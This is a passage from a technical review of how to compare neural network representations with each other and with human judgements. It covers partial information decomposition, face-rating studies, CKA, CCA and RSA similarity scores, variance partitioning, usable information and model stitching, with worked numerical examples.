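A researcher can record every activation in a network but usually has only a person's answers. These answers can serve as a source, alongside the model's answers, or as the target that a model has to predict. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) used them as the target in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, which remains the clearest application of PID to this kind of comparison. They wanted to know whether a network that predicts a person's judgements of faces relies on the same features as the person. Accurate predictions alone can't show this. For example, a person and a network may both recognise a horse, even though the network relies on a watermark that appeared on the horse pictures in its training data.

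### The face study

The 14 participants had worked at the same Glasgow institute for at least six months, so they knew the four colleagues whose faces the study used. On each trial, a participant saw six computer-generated faces, chose the one most like a given colleague, and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. Each participant completed 1,800 trials per colleague, or 7,200 in all. The faces came from a generative model with separate settings for three-dimensional shape and surface texture, so the researchers knew the features of every face.

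Daube and colleagues trained five networks with the same basic architecture on different tasks, using about three million images from the same generative model. One learned to place images of the same person close together, one to classify 2,004 identities, and one to classify identity along with properties such as age and emotional expression. An autoencoder learned to reproduce each image from a compressed code, and a view-invariant autoencoder learned to produce the frontal view of a face seen from any angle.

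The researchers then used a linear model to predict each participant's ratings from the activations in a network's most compressed layer. They fitted it separately for each participant and colleague, and tested it on held-out trials. They did the same with three benchmarks: the shape settings, the texture settings, and a pixel baseline that summarised the raw images in 512 numbers. The PID used a network's prediction and the shape-based prediction as sources, and the participant's actual rating as the target.

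The view-invariant autoencoder predicted the ratings best, closely followed by the ordinary autoencoder. Both did about as well as the shape settings. The other three networks did clearly worse, and texture did not help predict the ratings. The pixel baseline came surprisingly close to the autoencoders. The researchers' statistical model gave a probability of only 0.86 that the ordinary autoencoder was better than the baseline.

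The more accurate a model's predictions were, the more redundancy they had with the shape-based predictions. Daube and colleagues conclude that the better models succeed because they represent the shape features that people use. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because some correlation would occur anyway. Predictions that carry little information about the ratings can't have much redundancy with any others, and two sets of predictions must overlap if each carries most of the predictable information. Better evidence is that adding the shape settings to an autoencoder's activations didn't improve its predictions. If shape adds nothing, its unique information and the synergy are both close to zero, so redundancy is close to all the information that shape carries. That holds under any measure with non-negative atoms, although the test covers only linear predictions.

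The face study measured redundancy with CCS, which Ince, one of the study's authors, had devised. The researchers applied it after sorting the ratings and the predictions into three equally populated bins. CCS gives up monotonicity, non-negative atoms and the identity property, so two sources can share more information than one of them carries. In one of Ince's examples, the sources share 0.77 bits although one of them carries only 0.61. The redundancy in the face study is therefore not the fraction of a network's success attributable to shape. However, the researchers wanted to know whether both predictions fit the same behaviour on the same trials, and CCS, unlike BROJA, takes this into account.

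An earlier study of speech, *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech*, has the same design. Its sources are the predictions of two models, and its target is a recording of the listener's brain activity.

Daube et al. then tested whether the models and the participants used the same features. They used the ratings to reconstruct the face that each participant, or each model of that participant, associated with a colleague. The autoencoders' faces resembled the participants' more closely than the pixel baseline's did. Twelve other people tried to identify altered versions of the colleagues' faces. The autoencoders came much closer to human accuracy than the pixel baseline did when the faces were turned 30 degrees to either side. The baseline did slightly better than the view-invariant autoencoder on artificially aged faces.

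All the faces in the rating experiment had the same frontal view and lighting, so pixels were a good guide to shape. The redundancy calculated from those faces could not show that the pixel baseline would fail on other views. Redundancy describes a particular set of stimuli, so testing whether a model and a person use the same features also requires stimuli on which different features would lead to different answers.

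### Label, answer or feature as the target

The random faces in the rating experiment had no correct answers, so the true label was not available as a target. In other studies it is, and the choice of target then affects the result. Suppose that half of a set of photographs show a certain colleague. A model and a person each say whether a photograph shows the colleague, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Each therefore carries

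1 − (0.1 · log₂ 10 + 0.9 · log₂ (1/0.9)) = 0.531 bits

about the true identity. The model goes entirely by the jaw, which gives the right answer for 90 per cent of the photographs. The person either goes by the jaw as well, and so makes exactly the same errors, or goes by the eyes, which are equally reliable but mislead independently of the jaw. BROJA and MMI both give the following amounts of redundancy, in bits:

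| Target | Sources | Person uses the jaw | Person uses the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True identity | Model's answer, person's answer | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Person's answer | Model's answer, true identity | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| Person's answer | Model's answer, jaw | 1 | 0.320 |
| Jaw | Model's answer, person's answer | 1 | 0.320 |

When the person uses the eyes, the two answers carry 0.320 bits of information about each other. Both are right on 81 per cent of the photographs and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent.

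When the target is the true identity, redundancy shows that the model and the person both have information about who is in the photograph, but not whether they use the same evidence. When the target is the person's answer, the analysis examines what explains the person's behaviour, including mistakes. This suits a claim that a model works like a person, although a model that never makes mistakes would carry only 0.531 bits about the person's answers. Using a feature such as the jaw as the target allows the most specific claim, but the researcher has to know which features to test. Daube and colleagues could use such targets because they generated the faces themselves.

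In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (2018), Xu, Zhan and colleagues from the same laboratory had used facial features as the target and a network's hidden layer and output as the sources. They had no human answers to compare with the network's, and the quantity they called redundancy was co-information. Co-information is the same whichever of the three variables is the target, but it equals redundancy minus synergy, so the two can cancel.

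That symmetry limits how much the choice of target can matter. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) shows that swapping the target with a source changes redundancy and synergy by the same amount. If the person uses the eyes, making the person's answer the target instead of the true identity lowers redundancy from 0.531 to 0.320 bits and synergy from 0.211 to 0. Pica and colleagues call the remaining 0.320 bits of redundancy reversible and the lost 0.211 bits irreversible. By comparing all three choices of target, they divide the system into seven non-negative parts that don't depend on the choice.

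### Intersection information

One response to the problem is to count information as shared only if it is redundant with more than one variable as the target. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, used this idea to measure how much of a neuron's information about a stimulus also informs an animal's choice. Redundancy about the choice isn't enough, because a neuron can share information about the choice with a stimulus to which it is unrelated. For example, if an animal responds only to red squares, BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy about the choice between the colour and a neuron that tracks only shape.

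Pica and colleagues therefore calculate the BROJA redundancy twice and take the smaller value, which they call intersection information:

min { R(choice; stimulus, neuron), R(stimulus; neuron, choice) }

The variable before the semicolon is the target. In the red-square example, the second value is zero because the neuron carries no information about colour, so the intersection information is zero too. Intersection information cannot exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables.

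In one application of intersection information, researchers recorded 299 neurons while rats used their whiskers to tell textures apart. Spike timing carried about as much information about the texture as firing rate did. But the intersection information was 0.007 bits for timing and 0.003 bits for rate, which suggests that timing matters more for the rats' choices. The analysis depended on the rats' errors, because if a rat is always right, its choices can't be distinguished from the stimulus.

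Intersection information can be used to compare a model with a person by taking the true identity as the stimulus, the model's answer in place of the neuron's response, and the person's answer as the choice. It is then 0.531 bits if the person uses the jaw and 0.320 bits if the person uses the eyes, so it separates two cases that look the same when the true identity is the only target. But it no longer measures information that the person uses, because the model plays no part in producing the person's answer. Even for neurons, Pica and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish a cause of the choice from something that only correlates with a cause.

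### People who work with a model

A more recent study, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), supplied the results behind the argument about human-AI teams in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Riedl and Weidmann analysed answers that Chang and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. The PID uses 3,038 trials in which 343 people answered a question alone and then again with help from a language model. The sources are whether the person's first answer was right and whether the AI could usually answer the question by itself. The target is again different from those in the other studies, and records whether the final answer was right.

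BROJA gives positive synergy, positive unique information for the person, and no unique information for the AI. Riedl and Weidmann attribute the zero to their crude variable for the AI, which has one value per question and leaves out the conversation. They also note that synergy would be positive even if people chose between their own answer and the AI's without regard to which was right. To check whether people chose this way, they looked at the 1,395 trials on which the person and the AI disagreed. They added the rate at which people kept a correct answer of their own to the rate at which they adopted a correct answer from the AI. Indiscriminate choices would give a sum of 1, and the actual sum was 1.47.

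These results concern what people and models achieve together and provide little evidence about shared concepts. The variables record only whether an answer is right, so a person and an AI that choose different wrong answers are recorded the same way as a pair that choose the same wrong answer. Some redundancy could also arise because certain questions are easy for everyone.

### Whether errors must coincide

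The person who uses the jaw makes the same errors as the model, and the person who uses the eyes makes errors independent of the model's. A third possibility is that the model and the person are never wrong about the same photograph. In all three cases, the model and the person are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and each one's answers carry 0.531 bits about the true identity. The table gives the results in bits, with the true identity as the target except for intersection information, which uses two targets.

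| Quantity | Identical errors | Independent errors | Never both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMI and BROJA | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Co-information | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.262 |
| Intersection information | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.278 |
| CCS | 0.531 | 0.578 | 0.557 |
| SX | 0.531 | 0.588 | 0.590 |
| PM | 0.531 | 0.816 | 0.848 |

MMI and BROJA redundancy depends only on how each source relates to the target, so it is the same whether or not the errors coincide. Only the synergy differs, at zero for identical errors and 0.211 bits for independent ones. For independent errors, both measures give a redundancy of 0.531 bits, the top of the 0.320 to 0.531 bit range that non-negative measures allow.

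The three pointwise measures give more redundancy when the errors differ than when they are identical. To see why, consider SX with independent errors. Redundancy is the information in the statement that the model gave its answer or the person gave theirs. When both correctly answer "yes", the statement is "the model says yes or the person says yes". This is true for 99 per cent of the photographs that show the colleague and 19 per cent of those that don't, so it raises the probability of the colleague from 0.5 to 0.839, a gain of 0.7467 bits. When the model and the person disagree, the statement is equally likely to be true whoever is in the photograph, so it carries no information. When both are wrong, it loses 1.635 bits. The average is

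0.81 · 0.7467 + 0.18 · 0 − 0.01 · 1.635 = 0.588 bits,

which is more than either the model or the person carries. SX compensates with −0.057 bits of unique information for each, since an error that only one of them makes counts as private misinformation. With identical errors, the unique information is zero. A researcher who uses SX could thus detect that the errors differ, but only by looking at the unique atoms. The redundancy by itself would suggest that a person who uses the eyes has more in common with the model than a person who uses the jaw.

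*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a person's signal and an AI's signal as combinations of cues, and defines an overlap coefficient as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The overlap is one if the person has all of the AI's cues and zero if the two have no cues in common. When it is zero, their errors are independent, though both may still know a lot about the truth. This definition is sensible for deciding whether the AI's advice is worth having, since a second opinion is valuable when its errors are independent.

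Shared errors are better evidence than shared successes that a model and a person use the same concept. Any two competent observers agree on most photographs because both are usually right, whatever features they use. If they also make the same mistakes, the truth can't explain that part of their agreement. PID can measure that part if the target is the person's answer and the sources are the model's answer and the true identity. Under BROJA, the model's answer has 0.469 bits of unique information about the person's answer when their errors are identical, and none when their errors are independent. Intersection information leaves these bits out because it includes only information that is also about the truth.

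But requiring errors to coincide would be too strict. Suppose the model and the person judge by the same perfectly reliable feature, but each gives the wrong answer at random 10 per cent of the time. They use the same concept, but their errors are independent. Showing the person each photograph more than once would help to distinguish these slips from errors caused by a misleading feature, because slips don't recur reliably and the other errors do. If all of the person's errors are slips, the mutual information between two of their own answers to the same photograph is only 0.320 bits. A model with the same rate of slips then agrees with the person as well as the person agrees with themselves.

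MMI and BROJA are therefore enough to show that a model and a person are equally well informed about a label. Supporting the stronger claim that they rely on the same evidence requires comparing their answers to individual images, allowing for accidental errors.

### Differences between people

People also differ from one another. In the face study, the models predicted a participant's ratings better than other participants' behaviour did, and Daube and colleagues describe the participants as systematically idiosyncratic. The level of agreement between two people is therefore a more realistic standard for a model than perfect agreement with one person.

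The models in the face study had an advantage because the researchers fitted a separate set of weights to each participant's ratings. Attempts to derive ratings directly from the networks, without fitting, failed. The results therefore show that an autoencoder's activations contain features from which one can reconstruct a particular person's judgements, but not that the network by itself has that person's concept of a colleague's face.

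Pooling the answers of several people can hide such differences. Suppose that half of the participants judge by the jaw, as the model does, and half by the eyes. The intersection information is 0.531 bits for each person in the first half and 0.320 bits for each person in the second. If a researcher pools all the trials as if they came from one person, the model and this composite person disagree on only 9 per cent of the photographs. The model's answer then carries 0.564 bits about the composite person's answer, slightly more than the true identity does, and the intersection information is 0.531 bits, the same as if everyone judged by the jaw.

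A majority vote can also make a model seem more human than it is. If three people make independent errors on 10 per cent of the photographs, their majority is wrong on only 2.8 per cent. A model whose errors are independent of theirs carries 0.320 bits about any one person's answer but 0.464 bits about the majority's, because the vote removes most of the individual errors, which the model fails to predict.

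## What CKA, CCA, RSA and Procrustes scores assume

Researchers usually compare two networks without PID. They record both networks' activations on the same images and compute a single similarity score, with no label or answer as the target. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) cites a review that lists more than thirty such scores. Four are especially common: canonical correlation analysis (CCA), centred kernel alignment (CKA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) and the Procrustes distance.

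In the formulas below, X is a table of the first network's activations, with one row per image and one column per neuron, and Y is the corresponding table for the second network. Each column has its average subtracted. The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Score | Formula | Changes that don't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | average of the squared canonical correlations ρᵢ² | any invertible linear map |
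| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖) | rotation, reflection, overall scale |
| RSA | correlation between two tables of distances between images | rotation, reflection and overall scale, if the distances are Euclidean |
| Procrustes | smallest ‖X − YR‖ over all rotations and reflections R | rotation and reflection; overall scale only if the user equalises it first |

CCA finds the weighted sum of the first network's neurons and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller network has no dimensions left. CKA adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other, then divides by the geometric mean of the same totals computed for each network with itself. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019)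 shows that comparing XXᵀ with YYᵀ, which record how similarly each network represents every pair of images, gives the same number.

RSA also compares tables of this kind. The user chooses how to measure the distance between two images and how to correlate the tables. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out that the choice of distance determines which changes leave the score the same.

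CCA disregards invertible linear maps of a layer. A good argument for this is that the next layer's weights can undo such a map, leaving the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against it. First, any score that disregards these maps has the same value for every layer with at least as many neurons as there are images, so it can't compare wide layers on small samples. Second, it discards the relative size of features, which tends to be similar in networks trained from different starting points.

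"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" reports a test of the scores on ten copies of an image network, each trained from different random weights. For each layer, the test checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. This was true 99.3 per cent of the time for linear CKA and 10.6 per cent for CCA. The result shows that CKA can match layers by depth, but not what the matching layers have in common. In Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

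Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proves that RSA and CKA are identical if RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, centres both distance tables so that every row and column sums to zero, and takes the cosine between them. Many users of RSA skip the centring, which inflates the score. For the colour network and the shape network on the four coloured shapes, the uncentred cosine is 0.5 and the centred one is 0. Another common version, the Pearson correlation over the six pairs of different images, gives −0.5, although it approaches zero with many images of each kind.

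### The targets behind the scores

None of these formulas contains a target, but Harvey and colleagues show that CKA and CCA are averages over many targets. Let z be a target that assigns a number to each of n images. A linear readout predicts it with a weighted sum of the neurons, Xw. Harvey and colleagues define the best weights as those that maximise

(1/n) · zᵀXw − ½ · wᵀGw

The first term rewards a readout that rises and falls with the target. The second is a penalty whose form depends on the matrix G. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (1/n) · G⁻¹Xᵀz, so the best readout is

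Xw = K_X z, where K_X = (1/n) · XG⁻¹Xᵀ.

The best readout of the second network is K_Y z by the same steps. To measure how well the two readouts agree, one multiplies their values for each image and adds up the products, which gives zᵀK_X K_Y z. The next step is to average over targets. If a target's values for different images are uncorrelated and equally variable, the average agreement is Tr(K_X K_Y), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing by each network's agreement with itself gives

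score = Tr(K_X K_Y) / √[Tr(K_X K_X) · Tr(K_Y K_Y)]

This score is linear CKA if the penalty is on the size of the weights, and CCA if the penalty is on the size of the readout's output and the networks have the same number of dimensions. Two less common scores come from the same calculation without the final division. GULP is the average squared difference between the readouts, and the effective number of shared dimensions (ENSD) is their average agreement.

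| Score | Penalty on output | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | no | yes |
| GULP | yes | yes, with a strength the user sets |
| ENSD | no | yes, with a strength that depends on the network's variances |

A user of CKA or CCA therefore has a collection of targets they did not choose. The collection is odd for research on concepts because a concept usually gives similar images similar values, while these targets, on average, differ as much between two nearly identical photographs of a horse as between a horse and a car. Harvey and colleagues also derive a general formula, Tr(K_X K_z K_Y), in which K_z describes how the targets' values for different images vary together. A user could choose a K_z that favours smoother targets, or one that represents a single named concept.

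The penalty affects the score as much as the targets do. Penalizing large weights makes the readout pick up a low-variance feature only weakly, so a feature's influence on CKA grows with its variance in both networks. CCA corresponds to penalizing only the output, which makes low-variance features as easy to read as high-variance ones, so it counts them equally. Kornblith and colleagues reach the same conclusion directly from the formulas, and describe CKA as resembling CCA with each direction weighted by its variance.

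A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the two networks' readouts are close on average, although the distance is not itself an average of this kind. Close readouts don't guarantee a small distance, because the networks can differ slightly in many dimensions. Suppose both networks have the same total variance, scaled so that the squared Procrustes distance can't exceed 2, and the average squared difference between readouts is 0.02. The squared Procrustes distance is then at most 0.20 if the networks' similarity tables differ in effectively two dimensions, but at least 0.27 if they differ in effectively fifty.

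### A shared concept that scores 0.012

Suppose network A represents colour as +1 for red and −1 for blue, and brightness as +3 or −3. Network B represents colour in the same way, and size as +3 or −3. All combinations of colour, brightness and size are equally common, so colour has a variance of 1, and brightness and size each have a variance of 9. Anyone can read the colour from either network without error, so each network carries the full bit of information about it.

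Colour is the only feature in both networks, so the squared covariances between them add up to 1² = 1. Comparing either network with itself gives 1² + 9² = 82. Hence

CKA = 1 / √(82 · 82) = 0.012.

Now suppose that both networks represent brightness, and that only B represents colour. The squared covariances between them add up to 9² = 81, so

CKA = 81 / √(81 · 82) = 0.994.

The table gives other scores for the same two pairs, assuming many images. The Procrustes row lists a similarity, which is 1 minus half the squared Procrustes distance after scaling the networks to equal total variance.

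| Score | Both have colour, large features differ | Both have brightness, only B has colour |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.012 | 0.994 |
| RSA, Pearson correlation of squared distances | 0.012 | 0.994 |
| RSA, Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.200 | 0.894 |
| RSA, uncentred cosine of squared distances | 0.555 | 0.996 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.100 | 0.949 |
| CCA | 0.500 | 1 |
| Redundancy about colour, in bits | 1 | 0 |

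The redundancy is the same under every measure with non-negative atoms, and it ranks the pairs in the opposite order to all six scores. Harvey and colleagues' formula also gives this reversed order when colour is the target. For the first pair, both colour readouts equal the colour itself, so they agree perfectly. For the second, A's readout is zero for every image, so there is no agreement.

The first pair's uncentred cosine of 0.555 does not indicate moderate similarity, because it would be 0.549 even if the pair had no feature in common. CCA is 0.5 for the first pair because one of the two dimensions matches, and 1 for the second because A's only dimension is also in B. If A also had a faint feature of its own, CCA would be 0.5 for the second pair too, while CKA would be 0.988. CCA would then show that half of the dimensions match in each pair, but not whether colour is one of them.

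Harvey and colleagues also mention searching for the target on which the readouts agree most. This target is colour for the first pair and brightness for the second, so the search would show a difference between the pairs that the average does not.

Large features are sometimes the ones a researcher cares about. In the second-to-last layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10, Kornblith and colleagues found that the part two networks shared had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A high CKA there plausibly reflects the classes but is weak evidence about any concept represented by smaller features. The weighting also affects comparisons with brains. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports RSA and CKA alignment for many regions of the cortex. The two measures correlate at 0.91 across regions, but CKA gives relatively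 lower alignment in early visual areas and higher alignment in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex. The study attributes this difference to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components.

### The scores and the dispute over independent sources

These scores depend on how the sources relate to each other. The exact values of CKA, CCA and centred RSA are zero when the sources are independent, just as the independent identity property requires redundancy to be zero in the two-bit copy. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) find in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the usual estimates of CKA are notably biased when experiments record only some of the neurons.

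But a score of zero doesn't prove that the sources are independent. Suppose that blue, grey and red images are equally common. One network's activation is −1 for blue, 0 for grey and 1 for red. Another network's activation is 0 for grey and 1 for either colour. The second activation is a function of the first, and their mutual information is 0.918 bits, but their correlation is zero, and so are linear CKA and CCA. Kornblith and colleagues note that some nonlinear versions of the quantity behind CKA are zero only for independent sources, although these versions don't estimate mutual information.

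A larger difference from PID is that the scores don't depend on a target variable. The colour network and the shape network have a CKA of zero. Under BROJA, their information is all unique if the target is the coloured shape, all synergy if it is the exclusive-or of colour and shape, and a mixture of redundancy and synergy if it is the label "red square". A low score therefore can't distinguish networks that each carry different information about the target from networks that are informative only in combination. A high score can also hide unique information. In the pair that scores 0.994, network B has a full bit of unique information about colour.

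The photograph network and the drawing network, which read colour in different images, also have a CKA of zero. Here the score fits the view of BROJA's critics, who deny that these networks share information about colour.

All four scores also restrict which maps can connect the networks, so they depend on the form of the information as well as its amount. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) found that CKA and RSA in fully connected image networks closely track how well a rotation and rescaling of one layer can reconstruct another.

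### Shared variance can be negative

Regression studies do name a target, such as a person's ratings. To find out how much of the ratings two models explain in common, researchers fit one regression to each model's activations and another to both together. They then compare the fractions of variance explained, R², a method known as variance partitioning:

shared = R²₁ + R²₂ − R²₁₂

unique to model 1 = R²₁₂ − R²₂

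The formula for shared variance is the co-information formula with explained variance in place of mutual information. Shared variance therefore behaves like redundancy minus synergy. The "unique" part corresponds to conditional mutual information, which includes synergy as well as unique information.

For example, suppose that the target is colour and that one network's activation is the sum of colour and brightness, two independent features of equal variance. The other network's activation is brightness alone. The first network explains half of the variance in colour and the second explains none. Together they explain all of it, because one can subtract the brightness from the first activation. Hence

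shared = 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5.

The variance unique to the second network is 0.5, although this network cannot predict colour on its own. Treating the negative shared variance as sampling error and setting it to zero would hide a real synergy.

Shared variance does not correspond exactly to co-information, because variance and bits are on different scales. Suppose that ratings are the sum of two independent features and noise, all normally distributed with equal variance, and that each network represents one of the features. Each network explains a third of the variance and the pair explains two thirds, so the shared variance is zero. For normal data, a fraction R² corresponds to −½ · log₂(1 − R²) bits. Each network therefore carries 0.292 bits about the ratings and the pair carries 0.792, so co-information is −0.208 bits. MMI and BROJA both give 0.292 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy,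 even though the shared variance is zero.

### The same scores from differently organised neurons

Two networks can score high even if their neurons divide up the work differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) represent each neuron as a point positioned by its responses to all the stimuli. The points form clusters if every neuron specialises in one kind of stimulus, and can form a continuum if most neurons respond to several kinds. The researchers compare these clouds of points using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which depends on the distances between points within each cloud and doesn't require matching the neurons beforehand.

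Small networks were trained to recognise handwritten digits. For half of them, the training objective included an extra term that makes neurons with the same preferred digit respond more similarly. Accuracy was about 98.5 per cent with or without this term. The table gives average similarities to the networks trained without it, with 20 training runs per condition.

| Score | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
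|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The networks also differed on strongly blurred digits, where the ordinary networks averaged 31.8 per cent accuracy and the clustered ones 28.2 per cent. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that a well-chosen 5 per cent of the neurons gave scores close to those of the full population.

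These results are good evidence against inferring a shared mechanism from a high score. They are much weaker evidence against a claim of shared information, since both kinds of network identify the digits almost perfectly and redundancy about the digit would be high too. PID would also miss the difference if each layer is a single source, because it is invariant to re-encoding and so does not depend on how information is arranged among neurons. Treating every neuron as a separate source, as Ehrlich and colleagues do, might reveal the difference. Because the experiment created the clusters deliberately, it shows that the scores can miss such a difference, but not how often one arises in ordinary training. Bertram and colleagues still consider the scores informative about how well one can read out a population's responses to a given set of stimuli.

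### When neurons must match

For some networks, the kind of alignment these scores measure may guarantee that individual neurons match. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) distinguish weak from strong alignment. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if individual neurons match, apart from a scale factor. The paper's main theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers, every neuron in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity the task uses has a counterpart in the other network.

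The argument is easiest to follow for rectified linear units, neurons that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Their response has a kink at zero. An invertible linear map can stretch and mix responses, but it can't remove a kink. If the two networks had their kinks in different places, their next layers would not be linearly related, so the kinks must coincide. The fraction of neurons that match is at least m/d, where d is the width of the layer and m is the smallest number of neurons with which a network of that design can do the task. This minimum tends to be larger for harder tasks.

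A second theorem assumes alignment only at the last layer compared. If the networks are minimal, which roughly means that no neuron in a layer duplicates what others do, then the earlier layers are aligned too, except for a set of parameter values with zero volume. Both theorems have approximate versions for networks that are only nearly aligned.

Yamins and Nayebi show that a linear CKA close to 1 guarantees a good linear fit between two layers, so high values at consecutive layers can be a starting point for the first theorem. A low CKA proves little. Suppose that one network has nine copies of one feature and a single copy of another, and that the second network has the reverse. Both can compute the same function, but with M copies

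CKA = 2M / (M² + 1),

which is 0.22 for M = 9. Yamins and Nayebi suggest removing duplicates and differences in scale before computing the score. They cite a comparison of many models with brain data in which RSA and CKA correlated at only 0.64, and argue that duplicated features or uneven sampling of neurons could explain the disagreement.

The theory supports reading near-perfect scores as evidence of shared features, but only for efficient networks that solve the same hard task. It is unclear how many real networks qualify. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is often moderate or high, because large models keep improving as they grow, but they leave measuring it to future work. They also don't know whether training tends to reach the exceptional parameter values. The digit experiment is not a clear counterexample, since recognising digits is fairly easy and the clustered networks had an extra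 training objective.

A very good linear fit can still miss a concept, because the fit is measured as a fraction of the total variance and the concept may account for little of it. In the pair with a CKA of 0.994, network A's activations explain 90 per cent of the variance in B's but carry no information about colour. Network A could not have done a task that required both networks to encode colour, so the researcher still needs to know what the task requires.

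The theory also predicts that, among networks that perform hard tasks well, the quality of a linear fit should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA does. An earlier study by Bo and colleagues found the opposite. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to the many untrained networks in that study, which fall outside the theory. Their explanation is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested the prediction on networks that meet the theory's conditions.

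## Stitching, probes and matched features

Mutual information counts everything an ideal observer could work out from a network's activations, however hard the calculation. In many language models, this includes the entire input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in decoder-only Transformers, the usual design for language models, two different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last token.

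The proof treats the activations as a function of the model's weights that is smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic). The set of weights that give two particular prompts the same activations therefore either includes all possible weights or has zero volume. The proof rules out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the prompts different activations. Random starting weights therefore avoid such collisions with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't create any. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. They also recovered exact prompts from the activations at one layer, using an algorithm that tries tokens at each position until one matches.

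This complicates claims that models share representations. Suppose two such models process the same prompts, and the target is a label that depends only on the prompt, such as whether it mentions a horse. Each model's activations determine the prompt and therefore the label. Each model's activations carry the label's full entropy, as do both models' activations together, so the redundancy equals that entropy under every measure with non-negative atoms. The theorem also covers random starting weights, so the redundancy is just as high between an untrained model and a trained one.

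Ehrlich and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting the activations to a few levels, but that changes the network. The alternative is to count only the information a realistic observer could extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the activations allow only one correct answer about the input, but that computing it efficiently is difficult.

### Usable information

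Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class of predictors, V. Each predictor f looks at a source and assigns probabilities to the target's values. Its loss is the average surprise at the actual value, and the remaining uncertainty is the lowest loss that any predictor in the class can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ 1/f[x](y)

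Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with the best predictor that ignores the source:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The class of predictors must include some that ignore the source, so usable information is never negative. If the class includes all possible predictors, usable information equals mutual information. If it includes only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to R², the fraction of variance explained.

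The earlier example of boxes of coloured shapes shows how the choice of predictors matters. Box A holds the red squares and blue circles, and box B holds the red circles and blue squares. One network has a neuron for colour and a neuron for shape, each either +1 or −1. Another network has a single neuron that is +1 for box A and −1 for box B. Each network alone determines the box, so each carries 1 bit about it, and they share the whole bit.

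A linear classifier can identify the box from the second network but not from the first. Any weighted sum of the first network's colour and shape neurons has the same average in both boxes, because a weight that raises the sum for red squares lowers it equally for blue circles. The best linear classifier therefore ignores both neurons, and the first network's usable information is zero. A classifier that can multiply the two neurons recovers the full bit, since their product is +1 in box A and −1 in box B. If shared information is defined as the smaller of the two networks' usable information, the networks share nothing for the linear classifier and 1 bit for the classifier that multiplies.

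Usable information is therefore not invariant to re-encoding of the sources. Xu and colleagues defend this with the example of encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but is almost useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Decryption creates usable information, and so can a layer of a network. Usable information depends on the predictors allowed, so anyone claiming that information is shared must specify a class of predictors as well as a target.

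### How stitching works

Model stitching is a test of whether one network can use another's activations. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed a version of it in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) developed it into a general tool for comparing networks. To stitch network A into network B, a researcher:

1. keeps the layers of A up to some point and the layers of B after some point, and freezes both parts;
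2. inserts a small trainable layer, the stitch, that converts A's activations into inputs for the rest of B;
3. trains only the stitch, usually to minimise the combined network's loss on B's task;
4. compares the combined network's accuracy with B's own.

The stitch is normally an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. For convolutional networks, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) describes a stitch that applies the same affine map at every position in the image. The restriction is meant to stop the stitch from solving the task by itself.

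Almudévar and Ortega connect this procedure to usable information. They call A perfectly stitchable into B if the combined network's loss is no higher than B's. According to their central theorem, if B's remaining layers make the best possible use of B's activations and the stitch can be any function, this happens exactly when B adds nothing about the task once A is known:

I(Y; B | A) = 0

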